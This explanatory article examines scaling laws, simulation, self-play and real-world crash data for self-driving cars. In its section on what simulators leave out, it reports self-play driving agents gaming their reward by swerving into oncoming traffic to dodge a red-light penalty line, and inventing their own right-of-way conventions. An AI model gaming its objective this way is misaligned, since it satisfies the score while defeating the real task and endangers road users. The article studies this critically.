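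The three teams tested their models in two ways. In an open-loop test, the model receives a recording and predicts a path, and the researchers measure how far this is from the path the human driver took. The model never drives, so a mistake at one moment cannot affect the next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives a simulated car, so its decisions affect the situations it faces next. All three teams found that open-loop results kept improving with scale, but they got different results in closed-loop tests.

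### Waymo's 84 models

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters. Their 447,000 hours of recordings covered 5.6 million miles, all driven manually by Waymo's safety drivers. Each training example contained five seconds of traffic, and the model had to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

The models received data that other software had extracted from the sensor readings, rather than camera images. This data gave the position, speed, direction and size of each road user, the shape of the road, and the state of the traffic lights. The study therefore measures how scale helps with prediction and planning after other software has done most of the perception.

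With a fixed amount of training compute, a team can train a large model on few examples or a small one on many. The researchers set seven compute budgets, the largest more than a hundred times the smallest, and tried models of different sizes on each. At every budget, the error was lowest for a model somewhere between the largest and the smallest. As the budget C grew, the best choices grew like this:

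best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. (Both exponents have a margin of error, so the two factors don't multiply to exactly ten.)

At the same compute, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that a driving model needs more examples because most driving is uneventful, and fewer parameters because driving takes less stored knowledge. The smaller size helps carmakers because the model has to run on the car's own computer. At one byte per parameter, the largest model in the study takes up 118 megabytes. Even Tesla's HW3 can in practice run a network of about 800 megabytes on every picture, though a real car must also run perception software, which the study left out.

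A small model can also make up for its size by doing more calculation in the car. The team drew between 8 and 1,024 possible futures from each model and sorted them into six groups. Predictions improved with more samples, but beyond a certain point a larger model predicted better with the same onboard compute.

The team suspects, but did not test, that the constant in its scaling law comes mainly from the data and the inputs rather than from the unpredictability of traffic. The team cut about nine overlapping examples from each 30-second clip, starting a new one every 1.5 seconds, so much of the data was repeated. The list of road users given to the model also left out details that a camera would have captured.

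Waymo can get more training data by including the other drivers its cars record. When it trained models only on other road users, the models could still predict how the Waymo car would move. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two to three miles of a safety driver's own driving.

For the closed-loop test, the researchers gave each model a route, briefly retrained it to plan for one car, and let it drive through 30-second simulated scenes chosen to be varied and interesting. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible paths and the program chose one. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others could react. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or if its progress along the route was much greater or much less than the human driver's. The researchers adjusted every model to be about equally assertive, so that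 none could do better just by driving more boldly.

Failures fell along much the same kind of curve as the prediction error, again levelling off towards a constant. This is the best published evidence that scale improves driving as well as prediction. But the curve counts all failures equally, whether a car waits too long at a junction or hits a cyclist, so it does not show whether collisions fell as quickly as the total.

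The researchers tested the models only in simulation, and they warned that the range of compute they tried was too narrow to establish a power law for closed-loop driving. Waymo went further in its public summary, saying the result suggested for the first time that more data and compute could improve real-world performance, and that developers could begin to "know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models would help.

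### Diminishing returns from camera data

*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts a single path for the car over the next three seconds. Its inputs are one image from a front camera, the car's current speed and acceleration, and an instruction such as to turn or change lane. The Nvidia-led team trained it on 16 hours of driving, then repeatedly doubled the amount up to 8,192 hours. As the data grew, the average distance between the end of the predicted path and the human driver's actual position fell from about 1.6 metres to 0.91.

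The researchers rescaled the errors so that the largest, at 16 hours, was 1, and fitted this curve:

error = 0.543 + 1.358x^(−0.396)

Here x is the number of hours of training data. At 8,192 hours the second term is about 0.038, so the error is 0.581. Cutting the error by 1%, or about 0.006, requires lowering the second term to about 0.032, which takes roughly 12,000 hours of driving in total. Larger improvements soon require far more data.

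| Improvement on the 8,192-hour model | Extra driving needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 4,000 hours |
| 3% | about 29,000 hours |
| 5% | about 273,000 hours |
| more than about 6.6% | no amount is enough |

The limit of 6.6% is 0.038, the part of the error that more data can still remove, divided by 0.581. This is about 6 centimetres on the road. Tesla says its fleet generates about 4.4 million hours of driving a day, so it could collect 273,000 hours in an hour and a half. A company with that much data would soon reach this model's minimum error, and more recordings would not reduce it further.

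The floor is a limit of this particular network, though, not of driving by camera. A larger version, with 31.5 million parameters in total instead of 18.4 million, reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of driving, 63% less than the smaller one needed. Data and model size have to grow together, as they did in Waymo's study.

The estimates of extra driving needed are probably too low. To test their method, the researchers fitted curves to results from up to 2,048 hours of driving and used them to forecast results from longer periods. The researchers predicted that the model would need 4,793 hours to reach an error that actually took 8,192. For turns, they predicted 2,789 hours, about a third of the true figure.

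Other scaling forecasts have been more accurate. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports a prediction of a model's final error, made before training, that came within 3.6% of the actual figure. The model was eight times larger than any used to fit the scaling curve. But it generates video of driving and does not choose what a car should do.

The model's average error mostly measures how well it stays in a lane, because lane-keeping made up about 92% of the Nvidia data. Adding two side cameras hardly changed this average, but it improved lane changes and turns by 4% to 5%.

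In the closed-loop test, the team measured how far each model drove in a simulator before leaving the road. They used two motorway scenes with very little traffic, where the car mainly had to stay in its lane. The distance rose with training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 kilometre (36 seconds at 100 km/h), although the open-loop error kept falling as the data grew another 32-fold. Neither a larger planning network nor training pictures altered to resemble the simulator made any difference.

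In 1995, Carnegie Mellon's minivan steered itself for 98% of a trip across the United States with far less computing power. Lane-keeping by camera is therefore not that hard, so the plateau probably comes from the training method or the simulator.

### How small errors grow

The researchers think the plateau is partly due to "covariate shift", a difference between the situations a model meets when it drives and those in its training data. People driving on a motorway stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few pictures taken from half a metre to one side. A model that copies them makes small errors, and after a few seconds the car may be half a metre off. The model then has to steer from a picture unlike most of those it trained on, so its next error is likely to be larger and to take the car further from the situations in the recordings. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement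 and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls this compounding error.

An open-loop test can't detect the problem, because every new picture comes from the human's drive. Pomerleau had warned of the same weakness in ALVINN.

A driving model can make far more mistakes if it doesn't recover from the first one. Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, points out that a model deciding 20 times a second makes 1,200 decisions a minute. Suppose it makes one mistake in every 10,000 decisions in familiar situations. If it recovers at once from each mistake, it averages 0.12 mistakes a minute. But if the first mistake takes the car so far from the situations in its training recordings that every later decision in that minute is also wrong, the average is about 70, because roughly one minute in nine contains a first mistake.

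In this worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of decisions, so a drive twice as long has about four times the error. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) derives this result but notes that simple copying often works well in practice.

In an example from Kieto, a model with only 1.4 million parameters learned from 3.3 hours of driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and then drove for hours on empty simulated roads. Kieto saw no collisions. But the model had a lot of help. The simulator gave it the exact position of the middle of the lane, and many recordings began with the car slightly off-centre, so it had some examples of how to steer back.

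More recordings of good driving make a driving model less likely to make a first mistake, but they add few examples of how to recover from one. Engineers can let the model drive, see where it goes wrong, and add examples of what a good driver would do from there. They can also train it in simulation, where it can make mistakes safely.

### Why did Waymo and Nvidia get different results?

The two studies differ in so many ways that they don't contradict each other.

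| | Waymo | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Input | list of road users, road shape, traffic lights | camera pictures |
| Data | 447,000 hours | up to 8,192 hours |
| Model's output | many possible paths | one path |
| Simulated test | varied 30-second scenes | two quiet motorway scenes |
| Measure | collisions, and progress unlike the human driver's | distance before leaving the road |
| Closed-loop result | failures fell towards a constant | no gain after 256 hours |

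Waymo's model had an easier task because it received exact positions. If the car drifted half a metre, the model got the new position directly and didn't have to infer it from an unfamiliar picture. Differences between simulated and real pictures also could not cause it to make mistakes.

Errors also had less time to build up in Waymo's scenes. A car that leaves the road after 36 seconds on average will often get through a 30-second scene. Under Waymo's rules, leaving the road counted as a failure only if it also led to a collision or changed how far the car got.

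How much a planner gains from more data may also depend on whether it can represent more than one possible path. Suppose half the drivers in the recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A model trained to predict one path with the smallest average error may aim between the two and hit the obstacle. A model that generates many paths can choose either side. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that, in CARLA, planners predicting a single path gained less from extra data after about 8,000 training scenes. A planner that could represent several paths did worse with little data, but its gains did not slow in this way.

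Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) had already found a gap between open-loop and closed-loop tests in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Their team, which included researchers from Li Auto, used 4 million recordings, totaling about 30,000 hours, from seven cameras and a lidar. The open-loop error was proportional to X^(−0.188), where X is the number of recordings, so ten times the data cut the error by about 35%.

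In 100 reconstructed scenes, the closed-loop safety score rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 recordings, or roughly 1,500 to 5,000 hours. Scores for efficiency and following the route kept rising steadily. Baniodeh and colleagues say this study found a power law in both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but Zheng and colleagues report one only for the open-loop results.

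Zheng's team also found that the choice of recordings could matter more than the number. When they added 842 examples of cars joining a highway from a side road, while keeping the total at 2 million, the error on that manoeuvre fell by 17%. Doubling the whole dataset would cut the average error by only about 12%, according to their general curve. With enough training data, the model could also combine skills it had learned separately. After training on high-speed driving and on steering round obstacles at low speed, it could steer round obstacles at high speed without having practised it.

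Closed-loop driving can clearly improve with scale. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that improvements in simulated driving roughly followed a power law in most kinds of situation. Nvidia's test used only two scenes, so it is weak evidence of a general limit, but it is a good counterexample to the idea that better open-loop results always mean better driving.

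### Do open-loop scores predict driving?

Researchers would like to rely on open-loop tests because they are quick and repeatable. Baniodeh and colleagues found them a good guide when comparing larger and smaller versions of one design, but the tests are much less reliable for comparing different designs.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven systems. The rank correlation between average path error and simulated driving score was −0.36, where −1 means that systems with smaller errors always scored higher and 0 means no relationship. With only seven systems, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. The system with the smallest path error had the second-worst driving score.

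A newer open-loop score matched the driving score much better. It checks whether the predicted path would hit anything or leave the road, and whether it makes good progress. Across eight systems, its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90. But the part that checks for collisions had a correlation of only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. One reason is that the simulator deducts points for driving too slowly. The system with the best collision score came fifth in the simulator because it was too cautious. A high driving score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system is safe.

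Wang and colleagues suggest that small faults "snowball" over a longer drive. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds might lose about 2% of its open-loop progress score, but on a full route the same slowness may make it miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) tested 82 versions of a driving model in the CARLA simulator. The best existing open-loop measure had a correlation of 0.61 with the driving score. Giving more weight to moments when the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, which still accounts for less than half of the variation in the score. Weighting by uncertainty also usually helped in real-world tests with small remote-controlled vehicles.

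Part of the problem is that path error ignores what is beside the car. Two predicted paths may both be a metre from the human driver's, though one leads into an empty lane and the other into a lorry. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop tests often penalise acceptable paths that differ from the human's. It recommends testing on both real recordings and a simulator in which other road users react to the car.

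*Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined whether driving models' paths would introduce threats that the expert driver's path did not, using 151 difficult scenes from a Waymo dataset. Of three systems, the one whose paths were closest to the expert's on average added a threat in 65% of scenes, compared with 51% for the one whose paths were furthest away. These threats included poor-quality driving. Counting only collision risks, the figures were 17% and 9%.

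Some models now score higher than human drivers on benchmarks. *DriveZero* (2026) reports that a camera-based model, trained partly on simulated driving, scored 95.3 on a test where human drivers scored 94.8. But the test covers only a few seconds at a time, and the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the model does, so it can't show that the model would drive more safely than a person.

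### From average error to serious crashes

None of these studies measures how often a car would have a serious crash. Waymo's simulation counts collisions without recording how bad they were, and Nvidia's counts how many times the car leaves an almost empty road. Naumann and colleagues deliberately left rare situations out of their analysis.

Even Waymo's dataset is too small to measure such rare failures. At the American death rate, human drivers would cause an average of 0.06 deaths over its 5.6 million miles, so the recordings probably contain no fatal crash. Mobileye's target of ten million hours between failures is 22 times the length of all the recordings. Researchers would have to simulate about 1.2 billion ordinary 30-second scenes to see one such failure. They could use fewer scenes by choosing dangerous ones, but they would then need to know how often each kind of danger occurs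 on real roads.

Large errors may decline faster than the average error as training data grows. In the Nvidia team's fitted curves, the average error fell by about 42% between 16 and 8,192 hours of training data, while the share of paths ending more than two metres from the human's fell by about 60%. Nobody has shown whether the much rarer errors that kill people decline even faster.

For scale alone to make cars safe without a driver, serious failures would have to fall faster with added data than the average error did in Zheng's study. If they fell only at the same rate, making them a thousand times rarer would take about 10^16 times as much driving data, which is more than any fleet could record.

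## Can more data or simulation teach a car to handle rare situations?

Suppose a dangerous situation, such as a lorry shedding its load just ahead, comes up on average once every 10 million miles. The recordings in Waymo's scaling study covered 5.6 million miles, so they would be expected to contain it 0.56 times, and there is a 57% chance (e^−0.56) that they do not contain it at all. If they do not, no model could learn from them how a person handles it. In 10 billion miles, the amount Musk said safe unsupervised driving would need, it would come up about 1,000 times.

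| How often the situation comes up | Expected times in 5.6 million miles | Expected times in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|
| once in 100,000 miles | 56 | 100,000 |
| once in 10 million miles | 0.56 | 1,000 |
| once in 1 billion miles | 0.0056 | 10 |
| once in 100 billion miles | 0.000056 | 0.1 |

The strongest argument for a huge fleet is that it encounters rare situations more often. Waymo's taxis have covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, so they would have encountered the falling load about 20 times. Tesla's customers have covered 18.3 billion miles on FSD and would have encountered it about 1,800 times. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in 2025 that every week or month its fleet encounters things a person might see once in a lifetime.

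### Why 10 billion miles may not be enough

Rare events are difficult to cover because there are so many kinds. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds, each of which comes up once in 10 billion miles. A fleet that drives 10 billion miles will miss about 3,700 of them, and together those come up about once every 2.7 million miles. Mobileye's target allows one failure in about 300 million miles. If the car failed at every kind of event missing from its recordings and handled all the others perfectly, the fleet would have to record about 57 billion miles to reach that target. With ten times as many kinds, each ten times rarer, it would need about 570 billion.

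The example is too pessimistic in one way, because a car doesn't need separate training for every event. Slowing down for anything solid in the road deals with mattresses, ladders and loose dogs. But braking hard for a plastic bag on a motorway is dangerous, so the car still has to tell many unfamiliar things apart.

Someone also has to find the useful recordings. Ten billion miles at 30 miles an hour is about 333 million hours of driving, while 1,000 ten-second clips total less than three hours. A car cannot upload everything its cameras record, so its software must pick out the moments worth keeping. Hard braking is easy to detect, but if the car fails to recognise a hazard and drives past it, nothing in the car's behaviour marks the moment as important.

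Engineers then have to work out what the car should have done. In supervised driving, the person often takes over when something unusual happens. The recording shows how the person got out of trouble, but a good driver might have acted differently five seconds earlier. If the person took over early, nobody finds out whether the car would have handled the situation.

### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI work on Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, described progress as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. Karpathy said each nine takes the same amount of work, though each removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before. He thought Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

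At that pace, each nine takes 1.7 to 2.5 years. By Mobileye's early 2025 estimate, Tesla's cars were six nines short of its target, a gap that would take 10 to 15 years to close. On the more generous reading, they were four nines short, which would take 7 to 10 years. If the 25-fold improvement Tesla claims for version 15 applies to serious failures, it would add 1.4 nines in a single release, which is much faster than Karpathy's pace.

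His rule is an experienced engineer's impression, and he gave no measurements for it. It is also more optimistic than a scaling law. If errors fall as C^−0.5, for example, each nine takes 100 times as much compute as the last. The work for each nine could stay constant only if computing power and data grew fast enough to keep up. Failures also get harder to find. Once engineers have fixed the ones that happen every 1,000 hours, they must test ten times as long to find each one that happens every 10,000 hours.

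Karpathy said self-driving was "nowhere near done". He would call it done when driverless cars were so common that people no longer needed a licence, a much higher standard than a working taxi service. After a perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, he had thought the job was almost finished. In 2025 he still considered Waymo's fleet small and uneconomical, and pointed out that people at remote centres help its cars. He expected Tesla's approach to scale better than Waymo's.

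### Self-play

A company can also use computing power to replace some of the miles. In self-play, copies of one program practise against each other, as programs did to master Go. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, applies the method to traffic. Its simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by one neural network with 6 million parameters. The network starts out unable to drive. It earns points for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and loses them for collisions, running red lights and harsh movements. The training program keeps adjusting the network to score higher.

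Each road user has its own randomly chosen values for these rewards and penalties, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. When the network controls one of them, it isn't given the others' values, so it has to learn to cope with whatever they do. The traffic around it also gets better at driving as the network improves.

With eight graphics processors (GPUs), the team simulated 7.2 million kilometres of driving an hour. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about a billion miles, in less than ten days. It cost less than $8,000, based on the team's figure of under $5 per million kilometres. The training program skipped up to 80% of this experience, leaving out moments that had gone about as well as the network predicted, to focus training on those that had gone noticeably better or worse.

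Some skills appeared only after a lot of training. In one test, an accident blocked all but one lane of a motorway. Cars in the farthest lane still could not merge reliably after about 3 million kilometres of training, but every car got through after 90 million. This is good evidence that scale helps with complicated traffic.

The finished network beat specialised programs on three public benchmarks, although it had trained without any examples of human driving. In the Gigaflow simulator, it averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres for each crash reported to the police. But the same network controlled every road user in that test, and the team had set them all to put safety first.

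A test on 44,097 scenes from Waymo's recordings is more informative. The network had 187 collisions, and the team judged that it caused five of them and could have avoided those five. Each scene lasts 8 to 14 seconds, so the network had one avoidable collision every 20 to 34 hours. Many of the scenes involve merging or difficult turns, so the figure would be better in ordinary driving, but it is very far from Mobileye's ten million hours.

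Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they did all this in simulation and largely left out perception. The network received the positions and speeds of nearby road users as numbers, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors.

### From exact positions to camera pictures

Training a camera-based network in the same way would be very slow, because reinforcement learning can take billions of attempts and the computer would have to draw pictures for each one. Researchers therefore train a small "teacher" network that receives exact positions, then train a camera-based "student" to copy it.

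In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) built a simulator called Gigapixel that draws vehicles as plain boxes and lane markings as strips, and produces images about 1,000 times faster than a photorealistic simulator. A student model drives all the vehicles, and a teacher model supplies the action it would take in each situation that results, so the student learns to recover from its own mistakes.

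The student then had to drive from real pictures. The team paired photographs with box drawings of the same scenes and retrained only the part of the network that processes images, until a photograph produced nearly the same internal signals as its drawing. They left the part that plans the path unchanged.

The researchers tested the result in HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds real streets from recordings and scores driving out of 100. A network that predicts a single path scored 33.2 after self-play, while the same design trained to copy people scored 20.7. A design that chooses among 64 paths scored 38.5 after self-play and 35.7 after copying people. In Gigapixel, the copying method stopped improving after about 100 million steps of experience, while self-play kept improving.

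The self-play student did worse than the model trained on human driving in the hardest scenes, where other cars try to hit it. It gave way and often got stuck, while the other model tended to drive fast enough to escape. The self-play student's crashes happened at an average of 1.95 metres a second, compared with 5.27 for the other model, so its lower score partly reflects safer driving.

*DriveZero*, from the carmaker Xiaomi, also uses a teacher. The team trained the teacher in about 21 hours on 96 GPUs, starting from 922,703 recorded scenes in which it could then choose its own path. The student never drives during training but learns from the paths the teacher takes through recorded scenes. The researchers can create more of these paths by giving the teacher a different destination, such as a left turn where the human driver went straight.

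The student scored 93.9 on a short-range driving test after learning from human drivers. After learning from the teacher, it scored 93.6 without these extra destinations and 94.4 with them. So the teacher helped by supplying more varied examples, not by driving better than people.

The team also tried giving the teacher more computing power while it drove. At each decision, it compared up to 64 possible actions by simulating a second of traffic for each. Its average score rose only from 93.0 to 93.6. Xiaomi has installed the teacher in a few real cars, with other software supplying the positions of road users, and shown it driving on a crowded city road. The demonstration shows that skills learned in simulation can carry over to real traffic, but not how often the car would fail.

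### Rebuilt and invented scenes

Another approach is to alter real recordings. In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt recorded streets as clouds of small coloured blobs, which a computer can draw from new viewpoints. They moved the car up to two metres sideways or 20 metres forwards or back, or turned it up to 20 degrees. A planning program then worked out a sensible path from the new position, and the simulator drew what the cameras would have seen along the way.

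The team generated up to 237,000 simulated scenes from 100,000 real ones. Adding them to the training data, with no new recordings, raised driving scores by up to 8.6 points on a difficult test and 2.9 on a broader one. The difficult test includes rebuilt scenes with the car out of position, so the training resembled the test. But the same simulated scenes raised DriveZero's score in HUGSIM from 39.4 to 46.6, the best result at the time, though still less than half the maximum.

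The new scenes are different views of recorded events, so they can't show anything that didn't happen in the original, such as an object falling off a lorry.

A world model, which generates video of how a scene might develop, can show events that nobody recorded. Waymo (2026) announced one built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D scenes. Waymo's model can simulate an encounter with a tornado or an elephant. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios its cars* explains Waymo's reasoning. Most companies train such simulators only on their own driving data, which limits them to what their fleets have seen, whereas Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as camera pictures, so its cars can practise with both sensors.

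If videos of floods and elephants from other sources can fill the gaps in driving data, a company with a small fleet is at less of a disadvantage. But the generated events must be accurate enough to teach the car to respond correctly. A generated video of a flooded street may look convincing even if the water is the wrong depth or the lidar readings differ from what a real sensor would record.

### Models that reason in words

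Most people have never seen a mattress on a motorway, but they know what a mattress is and that it might slide. Some researchers hope to give cars such general knowledge by building on language models, which have learned from enormous amounts of text and pictures. One such model, NVIDIA's Alpamayo, describes in words what matters in a scene and what the car should do, then produces a path. If it works well, the car could handle an event it has no recordings of by reasoning from general knowledge.

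Writing out the reasoning takes time. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10 billion parameters. If each takes up one byte, the chip must read 10 gigabytes from memory for every word or piece of a word it writes. One of Tesla's AI4 chips, which can read 224 gigabytes a second, could write about 22 a second. A 20-word explanation would therefore take almost a second, during which a car going 60 miles an hour would travel 24 metres. Engineers can shorten the explanation, shrink the model or save the reasoning for unusual moments, but the method still has to be quick enough for emergencies.

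### Why do strong models fail at a simple turn?

Turning at a junction is one of the most ordinary parts of driving. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six publicly released driving models on 269 turns in three photorealistic simulators. On average, the models completed 36% of the turns. The last two rows of the table show a model the team trained and a replay of the human drivers' recordings.

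| Model | Approach | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | stages trained together | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | built on a language model | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | scores many possible paths | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | world model | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | reasons in words | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | further training in AlpaSim | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| adapted openpilot | further training in AlpaSim | 76% | 56% | 47% |
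| human recording | – | 100% | 89% | 88% |

In an open-loop test, 86% to 95% of the turns planned by four of these models succeeded. When the models drove the car themselves, they most often failed by leaving the road or hitting something beside it. Only about a tenth of the failures were collisions with other vehicles that the model had caused. Alpamayo's reasoning did not prevent this kind of failure. In HUGSIM, Alpamayo most often simply stopped.

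The team traced many of the failures to small errors in the direction the car was pointing. When they rotated a car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction, it failed between a fifth and a third of the turns it had previously completed. When they took turns that models had failed and corrected each planned path by the car's heading error, typically less than 2 degrees, about half of those turns succeeded.

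Human drivers make turns all the time, so recordings of their driving are unlikely to be short of turns, but they do lack turns that have started to go slightly wrong. Gao and colleagues tested whether such examples would help openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program that can keep to a lane but was not designed to turn at junctions. They left its vision network unchanged and retrained the other 5% of its parameters. After training on human recordings, it completed 51% of the AlpaSim turns, up from 19%. They then let it drive in the simulator and showed it the way back from wherever it strayed, which raised its completion rate to 76%. It also improved in the other two simulators, where it had not trained.

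To improve at the turns it drove by itself, the model had to train on its own mistakes. When the team deliberately pushed the car off course and trained the model to recover, it recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But this training did not help with the turns it drove by itself in any of the three simulators. Methods like SimScale, which also move the car artificially, may have the same limitation, although SimScale's scenes did improve overall scores.

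The same group entered a version of this program in NVIDIA's 2026 driving challenge and came third, ahead of most entries built on large general-purpose models. *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that collecting the simulated driving and training on it took about 36 GPU-hours. Training for longer or adding human recordings brought no measurable gain, which suggests that the kind of data matters more than the amount at this stage. But openpilot's vision network, with 353 million parameters, had already learned from a large amount of real driving, so this result depended on earlier training that took a lot of computing.

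These tests do not cover Waymo's or Tesla's software. Models completed an average of 64% of the turns in simulators their developers had used and 36% in other simulators, so some of the failures come from difficulty adapting to an unfamiliar simulator. Even so, the tests show that a model can have a near-human benchmark score and be unable to turn left reliably.

Emergencies are harder. Gao and colleagues cite a test of 28 kinds of dangerous event in which the best of 20 learned programs succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. Rules are appealing partly because "do not drive into anything" applies even to objects nobody has recorded.

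### What a simulator leaves out

A simulated car learns to score well under the rules of its simulator, which may differ from the rules of the road. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried Gigaflow's approach on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use the result in a real car. Their simulator marked a red light with a line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to avoid the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane to get round the line, then driving through the junction.

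The cars also learned their own rules of priority. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road that should have given way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the give-way line from the cars changed their behaviour in only one case. This convention works when copies of one network drive every car, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to stop. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies this as a general problem with self-play, since a program that only maximises its reward may behave in ways people cannot predict.

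The Tartu networks had about a tenth as many parameters as Apple's and scored far lower on the same benchmarks, so some of their faults may disappear with scale. Apple's network seldom ran red lights, although its red-light rewards were very similar to Tartu's, as far as the Tartu team could tell. But more practice cannot teach a car about something the simulator doesn't contain. Rowe and colleagues say that Gigapixel cannot represent debris, unusual obstacles, weather or lighting, which account for many of the rare situations that make driving difficult.

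A world model can generate the lorry, but only if someone thinks to ask for it or the model produces it by chance. Engineers rely on real driving to find the events they failed to imagine. Once a fleet has encountered such an event and its engineers have found the recording, they can rebuild it in simulation and vary it thousands of times, so they need one real example instead of 1,000. A fleet that has driven 200 million miles has only an 18% chance of having encountered an event that happens once in a billion miles, while one that has driven 18.3 billion has probably encountered it about 18 times.

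## What do the driverless services now on the road show?

Driverless taxis test the arguments about scale in real traffic. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The total a year earlier was 96 million, according to Understanding AI, so Waymo drove nearly two thirds of its miles in those twelve months, an average of about 480,000 a day.

### Who runs cars without drivers?

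Waymo opened its public driverless service in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It served ten American cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*) and 15 metropolitan areas by October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). It has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

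In August Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week and aiming for a million by the end of the year, according to Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving*. Most of the service is still in a few places. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area and more than 900 in Los Angeles, but only dozens in some of the newer cities.

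Tesla's service started in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors in the cars and now operates in parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida. By July 2026 it had driven 380,000 miles without supervision, less than Waymo covers on an average day.

The largest Chinese service is Baidu's Apollo Go, which operates in Wuhan and other cities. Baidu said it was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, close to Waymo's figure at the time. Pony.ai and WeRide also run driverless taxis in China. Unlike Waymo, none of the three publishes a record of each crash with matching mileage, so outsiders can't compare their safety with that of human drivers.

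### How often do Waymo's cars crash?

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. It left out motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use at the time.

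The main difficulty was that companies had to report even a scrape from a car park kerb, while about half of all crashes by human drivers never reach the police. The researchers started with 1,692 reports from all driverless-car companies and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped cases that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or had a person driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a Waymo with no driver.

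Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times the distance. It focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, and counts every such crash on ordinary streets, regardless of who was at fault.

| Comparison | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo crashes per million miles | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, crashes people would report | 4.06 | 1.28 | 68% | 60–75% |
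| IIHS, injury crashes | 1.49 | 0.28 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Waymo, any injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% | about 79–85% |
| Waymo, any airbag | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% | about 77–85% |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% | about 85–99% |

The ranges in the last three rows come from a simple calculation that allows for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes but treats the human rate as exact. The last row's range is the widest of these because Waymo had only about three such crashes, compared with the 58 that average drivers would have had.

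The human crash rate is not exact, though, and in San Francisco the estimates differ widely. Waymo puts the rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures by nearly half to allow for unreported injury crashes, which explains the whole difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix. In San Francisco, most of the remaining gap is probably because Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area.

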